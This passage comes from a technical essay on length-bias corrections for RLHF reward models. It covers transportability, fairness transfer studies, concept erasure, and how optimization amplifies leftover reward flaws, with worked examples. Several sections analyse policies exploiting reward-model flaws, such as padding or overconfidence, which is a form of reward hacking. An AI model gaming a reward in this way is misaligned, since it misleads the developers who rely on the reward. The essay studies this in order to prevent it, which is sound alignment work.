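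Human groups can differ from each other as much as from models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison by Findeis and colleagues (2025) of two collections of human preferences, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The rule "prefer neutrality over information" agreed with 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM and 40.8% in Chatbot Arena, so most of these choices followed the rule in PRISM and went against it in Chatbot Arena. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses with a shared rubric. Agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers used interviews to trace the consistent differences to incompatible clinical frameworks. Averaging more ratings would reduce noise, but it wouldn't settle which framework should define quality.

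### Lengths that the reference data don't contain

Any adjustment needs overlap, also called positivity. For each prompt, every kind of response that the policy may write must have some chance of appearing in the reference data. Without overlap, the data can't be used to distinguish between reward functions that agree at the observed lengths but differ at others.

For example, suppose all reference responses have between 50 and 150 tokens, and let L be length in hundreds of tokens. One reward equals 4L − L² at every length. Another is identical up to 150 tokens, then rises by one point per hundred tokens. Any method fitted to these data gives both rewards the same correction. If it subtracts 2L, a 300-token response scores −3 under the first reward and −0.75 under the second.

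Overlap must also hold for combinations of features. If the reference data contain many long responses and many without bold type but hardly any long responses without bold type, a regression has little basis for separating the effects of length and bold type. Some combinations can't exist. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a very short response has no room for many exclamation marks.

A sample can miss rare responses even when overlap holds in principle. In the bread example, the starting policy gave a 400-word answer 1% of the time, and this answer gained the most from an imperfect correction. A sample of 64 responses from that policy has a 53% chance of not including it.

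Reward models have an advantage here over most subjects of causal research because a designer can score any text, while a medical researcher can't observe how untreated patients would have fared with treatment. The designer can easily fill most gaps in length by asking the starting policy for very short and very long answers. The long ones may still differ from those a trained policy writes, and the designer needs human readers to find out whether they are any better.

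### When an adjustment carries over

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability states when researchers can apply a causal effect measured in one population to another. They draw a causal graph and mark every variable whose distribution or causes may differ between the populations. In the simplest case, the populations differ only in the distribution of a measured variable z that length does not affect, such as topic. Then

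E*[r | do(length)] = Σ E[r | do(length), z] · P*(z)

where the sum runs over the values of z and the star marks the new population. In words, measure the effect separately for each topic and average over the new mix of topics. With effects of −0.5 for coding and +1 for advice, a mix of 80% coding gives −0.2 without any new scoring. The formula requires the effect of setting length, rather than an ordinary regression slope.

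Training can change both the topics a policy writes about and what else its long responses contain, such as examples, headings or confident claims. The reward model still gives the same text the same score, so that part of the graph stays the same. But the formula works only if z includes all the differences that affect the reward.

*Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) gives a related condition for regression, calling a slope well specified if it is the same for every distribution of the regressors. Such a slope stays the same under any reweighting of the data, provided the weights depend only on the regressors and not on the outcome. Policy optimization does not meet this requirement, because it weights each response by exp(r/β), where r is the outcome.

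The earlier example, in which short answers score 0 and long answers score +2 or −2 equally often, shows the difference. Changing the proportion of long answers leaves the slope at zero. After training with β = 1, however, nearly all long answers score +2 and their average score rises to 1.93, so the reward increases with length.

Lamparth and colleagues call a correction sensitive to the reference data if changing only the reference set changes the kind of outcome, for example from success to bias substitution. They describe this as analogous to transportability but don't apply the formal theory, so they give no conditions that guarantee a correction will carry over.

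### Four sources of reference data

The preference data are already available and include the quality judgments a designer needs to decide how much of the length effect to keep. But they often contain only two responses per prompt, and other models may have written those responses.

A public benchmark lets researchers compare reward models on the same data. However, its curators chose the prompts and responses to test accuracy, and often selected pairs in which the better response is hard to recognize. The relationship between length and reward in such pairs may differ from the one in training.

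The theoretical case is strongest for using samples from the starting policy on the training prompts. The condition under which training leaves the length distribution unchanged applies to exactly these responses, and a designer can draw as many per prompt as needed. Lamparth and colleagues add that, if β is known, weighting the samples by exp(r/β) within each prompt estimates the optimal policy's distribution of responses. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy favors responses the starting policy rarely produces.

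Samples from a later policy cover the lengths and styles that training produces. But they exist only after a training run, and they depend on the reward used in that run. A policy trained on an uncorrected reward may write responses that a policy trained on the corrected one never would.

To illustrate how much the choice of reference data could matter, the table applies the invented curve 4L − L² to the mean lengths that Singhal and colleagues reported for WebGPT. The calculation assumes that lengths are symmetric around each mean.

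| Reference data | Mean tokens | Slope subtracted | Slope left around 100 tokens | Slope left around 230 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 169 | +0.62 | +1.38 | −1.22 |
| Starting policy | 100 | +2.00 | 0 | −2.60 |
| Policy after PPO | 230 | −0.60 | +2.60 | 0 |

No single line works at both lengths. Fitting on the later policy is the worst choice for a new run from the same starting policy, because it increases the initial reward for length from 2 to 2.6 points per hundred tokens. Fitting on the preference data removes less than a third of the original 2 points.

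A sensible default is therefore to use samples from the starting policy, add responses to requests for shorter and longer answers, and fit a curve within prompts. A short trial run on the corrected reward can then supply responses that the starting policy rarely writes. Later samples are more useful for refitting during training than for the first fit.

### Comparing slopes from two datasets

A test that takes little compute can reveal a fragile correction before any training. The test is to fit the within-prompt slope on two datasets that differ in a way the policy might, such as the preference data and samples from the starting policy, and compare the slopes. To judge whether chance explains the difference, one can resample whole prompts with replacement and refit both slopes, repeating this a few hundred times.

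The size of the difference matters more than its statistical significance. Suppose the slopes differ by 0.3 points per hundred tokens, and responses to the same prompt often differ in length by 200 tokens. The choice of dataset then changes the score difference between two such responses by 0.6 points. With β = 0.5, this multiplies the odds of the longer response by exp(1.2), or about 3.3, which is too much to ignore.

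A designer with only one dataset can use a method from Part II of *Models as Approximations*. Buja and colleagues refit the regression nine times, each time giving the most weight to observations near a different decile of the regressor. When they modeled counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts, the coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was high, although the ordinary regression found no significant effect. A length slope near zero could hide a similar change of sign, with a reward for length among short responses and a penalty among long ones.

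If the slopes differ, refitting by length and by topic can help find the cause. If the difference varies with length, the correction should be a curve, and if it varies with topic, each topic needs its own slope. If neither explains it, the responses probably differ in some unmeasured way, and the set closer to what the policy will write is the better guide. Agreement between the slopes is weaker evidence, because two datasets without any 500-word answers can agree perfectly and still give the wrong slope for a policy that writes them. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend a more demanding comparison, which involves fitting a correction on each of at least two sets with different kinds of annotators, training a policy on each corrected reward, and comparing the policies' features and true reward.

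## What fairness research found when adjustments met new populations

Lenders, employers and courts use statistical scores that can depend on a protected attribute such as race, sex or age, either directly or through correlated inputs. Fairness researchers used regression to remove this dependence years before anyone corrected a reward model for length. Some also tested adjusted models on people from other places, which gives evidence on how such adjustments work outside the data used to fit them.

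### Leaving an attribute out or holding it constant

Suppose an employer predicts job ratings from years of experience. Two past employees from group A had 1 and 3 years of experience and ratings of 1 and 3. Two from group B had 3 and 5 years and ratings of 7 and 9. Within each group, each extra year goes with one extra point, but group B's ratings are four points higher at equal experience.

Leaving group out of the regression doubles the slope on experience to two points per year, because group B has more experience, so experience partly acts as a proxy for group. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, identify this as omitted variable bias and say that many researchers wrongly assume that leaving group out makes a score fair.

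Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed instead that the employer include the group variable when estimating the regression, which gives experience its correct slope of one point. The employer then sets the group variable to its average value for every prediction.

Komiyama and colleagues (2018) regress every other input on the protected attribute and predict from the residuals, a method that *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) restates. For example, if an input is experience, the residual is a person's experience minus the average for their group.

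| Method | Predictions, group A | Predictions, group B | Gap between group averages | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use group and experience | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Leave group out | 1, 5 | 5, 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Hold group at its average | 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Keep only residuals | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Use neither input | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 | 10 |

Pope and Sydnor's method stops experience from acting as a proxy for group, but it keeps the two-point gap that comes from experience itself. It is also more accurate than their comparison method, which bans experience outright. Komiyama's method removes the whole gap. Least squares guarantees only that the residuals have zero correlation with the attribute on the fitting data, although *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* describes the resulting predictions as independent of it.

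*A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022) objects that full residualization gives up too much predictive power. Komiyama and colleagues compromise by letting the user cap the share of explained variance that comes from the attribute. The loss may also be smaller than it looks, because the table measures error against past ratings. If supervisors favored group B, a fair model should match those ratings less closely.

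Each method has a counterpart for rewards. Holding length at its average subtracts the length term of a joint regression, as Lamparth and colleagues do. Keeping only residuals removes everything that length predicts, including any credit for content that tends to come with it. Leaving the attribute out would mean not giving the reward model a word count, which achieves little because its input is the whole response.

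### Giving every group the same distribution

Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) therefore change each input so that its whole distribution is the same in every group. They find each person's rank within their group and replace the person's value with the value at that rank in a common "median" distribution.

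In an example invented by Feldman and colleagues, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair moves both groups to a common distribution with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The order within each group stays the same, and nobody can tell from a repaired score which group a person belongs to. Feldman and colleagues define this last property using probabilities estimated from the dataset's rows, so it may not hold for people outside the dataset.

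Repairing inputs one at a time may not be enough even on that dataset. Suppose two inputs are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both groups, but they always match in group A and always differ in group B. Their sum is then 0 or 2 in group A and always 1 in group B, so a model that uses the sum can separate the groups even though each input has the same distribution in both.

Johndrow and Lum adjust the inputs one at a time. They replace each value with its rank among people who have the same protected attribute and the same values for the inputs already adjusted, then convert the rank back to the input's original scale. If they know the conditional distributions exactly, the adjusted inputs are jointly independent of the attribute. In practice they have to estimate these distributions, and errors in the estimates can leave the adjusted inputs dependent on the attribute.

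One test of the method used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would be arrested again within two years of release. Adjusting six inputs, including age and number of prior offenses, gave the predictions nearly the same distribution for each race and reduced accuracy only slightly. Race and prior offenses could be related differently in another county, in which case the Broward adjustment would remove too much or too little.

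### From one state or hospital to another

The main transfer experiments adjusted a model's predictions rather than its inputs, but these adjustments were also guaranteed only on the data used to fit them. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census surveys to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained a model on one state and set thresholds by race so that it predicted a high income equally often for each group (demographic parity). They then applied both to the 49 other states.

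Accuracy and the gap between groups could each rise or fall unpredictably, and a model that achieved parity in its home state could lose it in another. The adjustment reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

Parity held up better over time than across states. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year through 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the gap between groups hardly changed, with or without an adjustment. They don't settle why, but the national population may change less in four years than populations differ between two states.

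They also compared one national model with separate models for each state. A national adjustment reduced the gap between White and Black people from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3, with 79.2% accuracy. Separate models and adjustments for each state gave a national gap of −0.6 points and 80.2% accuracy. The extra accuracy seems to come from training separate models, because the adjustment lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points in both cases. The 0.3-point gap pools all the states, so individual states could still have large gaps in opposite directions.

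Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, found larger failures in medicine. They trained a model to recognize skin conditions on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service. Its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups on US test cases, but by 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They had not adjusted the model for fairness, so the result shows only that similar performance across groups in one population can disappear in another.

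Their second study did include an adjustment. The researchers trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days, using data from general units, and tested it on cardiac units in the same Boston medical center. Before the adjustment, accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both kinds of unit. Adjusting the predictions for equalized odds, which requires equal false-positive and false-negative rates across age groups, reduced the accuracy gap to 0.8 points in the general units but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. The violation of equalized odds fell almost to zero in the general units but rose from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units.

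Schrouff and colleagues list conditions that guarantee a model's properties will carry over to a new population. Like the transportability conditions, these conditions depend on which parts of a causal graph change.

| Property of the model | It carries over if |
|---|---|
| Error rate for given inputs | The outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in both populations |
| Demographic parity gap | Within each group, the inputs have the same distribution in both populations |
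| Equalized odds gap | Among people with the same group and outcome, the inputs have the same distribution in both populations |

The second condition would hold if only the mix of groups changed. In the intensive-care study, the cardiac patients were older and more often male, but they also had different illnesses and treatments even after the researchers accounted for age and sex.

In the second condition, length can take the place of the group, and the response can take the place of the inputs. Parity then means that the average corrected reward is the same at every length. The condition is that the mix of responses at each length stays the same, in which case parity still holds after training. But optimization favors the higher-scoring responses at each length, so the mix stays the same only if all responses of equal length to a prompt have equal scores. Such a reward couldn't improve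 anything except length, so any useful corrected reward fails the condition, although the averages might still stay equal by luck.

### Erasing a concept from a representation

Instead of adjusting inputs or predictions, a designer can remove an attribute from a model's hidden state. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues prove that the following three statements are equivalent:

- Every number in the hidden state has zero covariance with the label.
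- The average hidden state is the same for every value of the label.
- No linear predictor of the label does better than a constant guess, under any convex loss.

The method makes all three true while changing the hidden states as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. It rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling.

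The theorem may help explain why Fein and colleagues could still detect wordiness in one model after removing the direction that a trained classifier used. Removing one direction prevents every linear classifier from detecting wordiness only if that direction runs between the average wordy state and the average concise one. A trained classifier generally uses a different direction.

The proof assumes that the designer knows the averages and covariances exactly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested the method with estimates from data, using images of faces, four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes. On the fitting data, a linear classifier ranked a random image with the erased attribute above a random image without it exactly 50% of the time, as the theorem requires. On images of other people from the same collection, linear classifiers reached about 54–55%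 and nonlinear ones 86–90%. The linear guarantee therefore weakened only a little on new samples from the same population, but the experiment didn't test a different population.

A second experiment, on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, shows a conflict between pooled and within-group erasure. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The covariance between the hidden state and the tube label has two parts:

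total covariance = average covariance within each diagnosis + covariance between the diagnosis averages

If the hidden state still separates the diagnoses linearly, the second part is not zero, so the first part must take the opposite value to make the total zero. A pooled length correction creates a length penalty within prompts in the same way, with prompts in place of diagnoses.

Pooled erasure reduced a linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, where 0.5 is chance. Among images with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear classifier could still detect the tube at 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. When He and colleagues fitted the erasure within each diagnosis instead, it hid the tube about equally well (0.767) but left collapsed lungs much easier to detect (0.865). They also tested a regression method from medical imaging that subtracts the overall difference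 between images with and without a tube. Among images with the same diagnosis, this method made the tube easier to detect than in the original data, by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the vision model.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object more broadly, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, that removing a concept can destroy features the designer wants to keep. They studied a method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted concept and removes the direction it uses. They prove that the classifier may also use wanted features that correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features would predict it perfectly. This happens because the training objective favors wide margins between classes, and using both kinds of features can widen the margin.

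In one of their experiments, the unwanted concept was sentence length. They began with a model that detected number words such as "fifteen" and did not use length at all, so a good removal method should have left it unchanged. Repeated removal reduced its accuracy to 50%, which is chance. Stopping early could make the model sensitive to length. When length and number words agreed in 80% of the data, changing the length alone moved the model's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the stage where accuracy first dropped.

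LEACE does not train a classifier and removes only one direction for a two-valued label, so it avoids the damage from repetition. It can still remove something useful. Suppose a hidden state has one number for words and one for content, and the reward equals the content number. Long answers average one unit more on words and half a unit more on content. Removing the direction between the two averages, as Fein and colleagues' length probe does, changes the reward to

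0.8 · content − 0.4 · words

Long and short answers now have the same average reward, but padding, which used to have no effect on the reward, now lowers it. LEACE would generally use different weights, but it would also have to remove the half-point advantage that long answers had because their content was better.

### When the score changes the population

These studies are a poor guide to how well a reward correction will hold up under training, because their new populations, such as patients with skin conditions in Colombia, did not arise in response to a model's scores. Training shifts a policy's outputs toward whatever the corrected reward still scores highly.

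Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses score three points above the rest because of an error in the correction. In a new population that arose independently of the score, that share could rise or fall. With β = 0.5, optimization multiplies the odds of these responses by exp(6), about 403, and raises their share to 80%. A correction can therefore transfer well between datasets and still fail in training. A policy can also change the length of its responses to get a better score, which a job applicant can't do with their age.

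Strategic responses to scoring rules are a closer parallel. If a lender's score favors people with several credit cards, some applicants will open more cards, and the number of cards may then predict repayment less well. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction, because using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Repeated refitting converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model.

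A length correction can be stable in the same sense. Suppose the reward follows the earlier curve, 4L − L², where L is length in hundreds of tokens, β is 2, and the starting policy's lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. Training on this reward raises the mean to 120 tokens, and the reward's slope on the new responses is 1.6. Subtracting 1.6L from the reward and training again from the same starting policy gives a mean of 104 tokens, where the original reward's slope is 1.92. Further rounds bring the slope to 2 and the mean back to 100.

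A stable correction isn't necessarily the best one, as Perdomo and colleagues point out for models in general. In this example, the process ends at 100 tokens even if 150 would serve readers better.

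## What optimization does to a corrected reward

A correction sets the correlation between reward and length to zero on the reference data. Training responds to a different quantity, the covariance between reward and length among the responses that the policy currently gives. The formula for the optimal policy makes this precise. Write t = 1/β, so that t = 0 is the starting policy and a larger t means a weaker KL penalty, and write r′ for the corrected reward:

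π_t(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(t · r′(x, y)) / Z_t(x)

As t grows from 0 to 1/β, the policy moves from its starting point to the optimum. A real training run may take a different path, but it ends at the same policy if it reaches the optimum.

### Mean length follows the current covariance

For a single prompt, the mean length along this path is

E_t[z] = E₀[z · exp(t · r′)] / E₀[exp(t · r′)]

where z is length and E₀ averages over the starting policy's responses. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

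dE_t[z]/dt = E_t[z · r′] − E_t[z] · E_t[r′] = Cov_t(z, r′)

During optimization, mean response length across prompts changes at a rate equal to the average within-prompt covariance between length and corrected reward under the current policy. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states this identity for any feature and any score.

A within-prompt correction fitted on the starting policy's own samples makes the average within-prompt covariance between the corrected reward and length zero at t = 0. Mean length therefore doesn't change to first order, although it may rise on some prompts and fall on others. At larger t, the covariance can take any value.

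A correction fitted on other data doesn't prevent a change in mean length, even to first order. In the earlier WebGPT illustration, a line fitted on the preference data left a slope of 1.38 points per hundred tokens around the starting policy's mean length. If that policy's lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the covariance between corrected reward and length is 1.38 × 0.5² ≈ 0.35, so mean length starts to rise by about 35 tokens per unit of t.

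The total change also has an exact formula, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives:

E_t[z] − E₀[z] = Cov₀(z, exp(t · r′)) / Z_t

Residualization removes the covariance between length and the corrected reward r′, but mean length stays constant during optimization only if length has zero covariance with exp(t · r′). The exponential gives the highest-scoring responses far more influence than an ordinary regression does.

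*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how a reward's remaining dependence on length affects response length during policy optimization. Its reward was a learned score for mathematical solutions that favored short ones. The score's correlation with length was −0.43 among responses to the same problem with the same outcome. At four increasing strengths of length correction, response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The strongest correction replaced a drift toward short responses with a similarly large drift toward long ones.

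### Equal averages with unequal spread

In an earlier example, long answers scored −2 or +2 and short ones always scored 0. Both lengths averaged zero, so a fitted line or curve had nothing to subtract. Both averages are still zero if the short answers instead score −1 or +1 and all four combinations of length and score are equally common.

At t = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of each answer by the exponential of its score. The two kinds of long answer get weights of 7.39 and 0.14, and the two kinds of short answer get 2.72 and 0.37. Long answers therefore get 7.52/(7.52 + 3.09), or 71%, of the total weight.

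| t = 1/β | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of long answers | 50% | 52% | 58% | 71% | 88% |

The share hardly moves at first and then climbs. Differentiating the covariance once more shows why. At t = 0 its rate of change is

Cov₀(z, (r′ − E₀[r′])²)

which is positive when the rewards of longer answers vary more. Here their variance is 4, compared with 1 for short answers. For small t the shift grows with t², so a short trial run with a strong KL penalty may show almost nothing.

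Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. With N = 4, the winner is long if at least one of the four draws scores +2 (68.4% of the time) or if all four score −2 (0.4%), for a total of 69%. With N = 2 the total is exactly 50%, so a best-of-2 test of this correction would not reveal the problem.

Unequal spread of this kind is plausible in practice, because a long answer has room for more useful content and also for more mistakes.

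### Independence protects at every β

As noted earlier, training leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged if reward and length are independent within each prompt under the starting policy. The proof takes three lines. For any function h of length,

E_t[h(z)] = E₀[h(z) · exp(t · r′)] / E₀[exp(t · r′)]

= E₀[h(z)] · E₀[exp(t · r′)] / E₀[exp(t · r′)]

= E₀[h(z)]

The second line uses independence. Setting h to 1 on any range of lengths and 0 elsewhere shows that the probability of that range stays the same for every t. The result also covers best-of-N selection, because the winner depends only on the scores, which carry no information about length.

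No weaker condition works at every β. If the distribution of lengths never changes, E₀[exp(t · r′)] must be the same at every length for all t. For bounded rewards, these expectations determine the whole distribution of rewards, so that distribution must also be the same at every length.

A designer who has settled on one β needs less. Instead of subtracting the average reward at each length, the designer can subtract

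β · log E₀[exp(r/β) | x, z]

which makes the exponential average equal at every length. In the example with β = 1, this takes 1.33 points from long answers and 0.43 from short ones, and the optimal policy gives each half of the time. The price is a much harder estimate, since a few high-scoring responses dominate the exponential average and the sample may not include them. It also protects only at the chosen β.

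All of this describes the optimum, which real training only approaches. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any other policy μ falls short of the maximum of the objective by exactly β · KL(μ ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal policy. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on differences in probability, a shortfall below 0.02β guarantees that the share of long answers is within ten percentage points of the prediction. This threshold is 0.02 points of reward when β = 1, but only 0.0004 when β = 0.02, a value that Lamparth and colleagues use in their training runs. When the penalty is that light, the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

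### What happens to features the correction didn't target

The earlier formula for how a length correction changes average quality has a general version for any other feature φ, such as confidence or bold type. If a designer removes the length term b · z from the reward gradually, at a fixed β, the mean of φ changes, per unit of the term removed, at the rate

−(b/β) · Cov(φ, z)

where the covariance is again within prompts and under the current optimal policy. If longer answers contain more hedges, a correction that penalizes length reduces hedging. Any feature that varies with length will usually move.

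Lamparth and colleagues compare the optimal policies for the corrected and original rewards at the same β. They classify each correction by whether true reward changed and whether the mean of any off-target nuisance feature changed.

| True reward | No off-target feature changes | Some off-target feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
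| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

A feature counts as a nuisance here if it makes no difference to expected true reward on the reference data when the other measured features are held fixed. The classification therefore excludes shifts in any feature that carries some information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather miss some cases of substitution than report false ones.

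The name "no effect" is misleading because that cell would include a correction that halves the length of every answer without changing true reward or any off-target feature. Many users would welcome such a correction. Lamparth and colleagues suggest also reporting the KL divergence between the two policies, which distinguishes a correction that changed the policy from one that did nothing.

### Four starting policies with identical scores on the reference data

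Their main theorem concerns tests that use only the reference data, which may include the original reward, the corrected reward, every feature and the true reward of each response. Such tests include accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length, and any combination of such scores. The theorem states that there are four starting policies for which all these scores are identical, but the same correction succeeds for the first, succeeds with side effects for the second, causes bias substitution for the third and overcorrects for the fourth.

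The proof describes each response by three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone, and the learned reward is

length + confidence + quality

On the reference data, length, confidence and quality are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. The regression gives length a slope of 1, so the corrected reward is confidence + quality. None of this depends on the starting policy, so every score on the reference data is the same whichever policy the designer trains.

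The four starting policies also have features with mean zero and variance one, but these features are correlated. Each policy's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying this density by exp(c · y/β), where c · y is a linear reward, shifts its mean to Σc/β and leaves Σ unchanged. The original reward has c = (1, 1, 1) and the corrected one has c = (0, 1, 1), so the correction moves the policy's mean by −1/β times the first column of Σ, which contains the variance of length and its covariances with confidence and quality.

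With β = 1, mean length falls by one standard deviation in all four cases. The other changes depend on the correlations. (The proof allows any small positive number where the table has +0.1.)

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
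| +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The third policy also shows that a zero slope on the reference data does not prevent length from increasing during training. Its mean answer length rose by 0.6 standard deviations after training on the corrected reward, because its confident answers tend to be long and the corrected reward still scores confident answers higher.

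The proof uses Gaussian features only for convenience, but it does require a starting policy whose features are related differently from those in the reference data. The theorem no longer applies if the reference data were sampled from the starting policy and β is known, because the reweighting described earlier can then estimate the features and true reward of both optimal policies.

The theorem shows that a benchmark can fail to separate the four outcomes, but not how often it does. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. This is the same kind of failure, though one case proves little about corrections.

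### A fall in an off-target feature also counts

The definition of bias substitution counts any increase or decrease in an off-target feature. It is broader than the name, which suggests that a policy stops exploiting length and exploits something else more. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, for instance, confidence falls.

For that third policy, training on the original reward raises mean confidence from 0 to 1.5, and training on the corrected reward raises it to 1.0. The correction reduces the exploitation of confidence by a third, but it is still harmful because mean quality rises to only 1.0 instead of 1.1. Most readers would call this an overcorrection that happened to reduce a second bias.

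The theorem still holds under a stricter definition. Changing the third policy's correlation between length and confidence from +0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise from 0.5 under the original reward to 1.0 under the corrected one. Quality still falls by 0.1, and the scores on the reference data are still identical. A negative correlation is also more realistic, because hedging adds words. In a GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made answers more confident.

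A better definition would depend on whether the correction moved the policy toward or away from a feature's desirable level, such as confidence that matches accuracy. When no such level is known, the size and sign of each change are more informative than a label.

Requiring a change of exactly zero causes a second problem. Almost every measurable feature has some correlation with length within prompts, so almost every length correction shifts something. Even in the Gaussian model, clean success and overcorrection occur only when the correlation between length and confidence is exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues therefore add tolerance bands, set by default to the margin of error of each estimate. These bands shrink as the sample grows, so in a large enough study even a trivial shift counts as a side effect. Tracking more features also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which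 reaches 40% with ten independent features and 95% bands. Lamparth and colleagues accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real shifts. They also mention bands based on a meaningful effect size, which would suit a designer deciding whether to use the correction.

### What is enough to tell the outcomes apart

The matching positive result is that the outcome follows from three things: the mean of each feature under both optimal policies, the mean true reward under both, and a list of which features are nuisances. The proof is short, since these are the quantities that define the outcomes. Its assumptions are mostly technical:

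- Rewards and features are bounded on the starting policy's responses.
- No feature is an exact linear combination of the others on the reference data.
- For almost every response in the reference data, another possible response differs in one chosen feature and matches it in all the others.

The last assumption can fail in practice, since some combinations of features can't exist.

The practical demands are greater, because someone has to measure true reward on the trained policies' responses, and true reward is the quantity that developers build reward models to approximate. The result also covers only the features on the list, so a designer who tracks only confidence and formatting won't notice that a correction has shifted sycophancy. And because the classification compares means, it misses a policy that becomes overconfident on half of its answers and too hesitant on the other half.

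### Low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy

Making the corrected reward accurate on the reference data does not necessarily prevent these problems. As Lamparth and colleagues summarize it, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that bounding a reward model's expected error cannot in general guarantee low regret, which is the amount by which a trained policy falls short of the best achievable one. Low expected error can also accompany high regret under a KL penalty, when the optimal policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy rarely gives.

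For example, suppose 99.9% of the starting policy's responses have a true reward of 0, and the corrected reward scores them correctly. The other 0.1% are padded in some unusual way and have a true reward of −1, but the corrected reward gives them +7. The average error is 8 × 0.001, or 0.008 points, which would count as excellent on any benchmark. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a padded response by exp(7), about 1,100, so the share of padded responses rises from 0.1% to 52%. The average true reward falls from about 0 to −0.52.

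*How to post-train on a surrogate* gives the regret on the full objective, including the KL penalty, as β times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the optimal policy for the true reward. Here the regret is 3.4 points, more than 400 times the average error.

If the corrected reward is within ε of the true reward on every response, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, the regret from optimizing it is at most 2ε. But no finite sample can establish that the error stays within ε on all possible responses.

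### Length pressure from the optimizer

All the changes in length described so far came from the reward. The training algorithm can also affect length, so length may change even when the reward is independent of it.

GRPO is the best-known case. For a group of G responses to one prompt, it maximizes the average of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ)

as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out. Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, t now counts tokens, Aᵢ is the response's advantage, and ρᵢₜ compares the token's current probability with its probability when the response was sampled. The factor 1/|yᵢ| spreads the advantage over the tokens. In a 100-token answer with an advantage of 1, each token gets a weight of 0.01, while in a 400-token answer with the same advantage it gets 0.0025.

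*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the consequence for tasks with right and wrong answers. Short correct answers get more reinforcement per token than long ones, while long wrong answers get a smaller penalty than short ones, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long.

Dividing each answer's advantage by its length can undo the protection that comes from making reward independent of length, as an idealized calculation shows. Suppose a prompt has four equally likely answers, one right and one wrong at each of two lengths, 100 and 400 tokens. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so reward is independent of length. Assume that training can change each answer's probability freely, that there is no KL penalty, and that the push on each answer is its advantage divided by its length. At the first instant, the share of long answers doesn't change. But the right answer gains on the wrong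 one four times as fast at 100 tokens as at 400, so short answers soon have the higher average reward. By the time the wrong answers have disappeared, the share of long answers has fallen from 50% to about 25%. Without the division by length, it stays at 50%.

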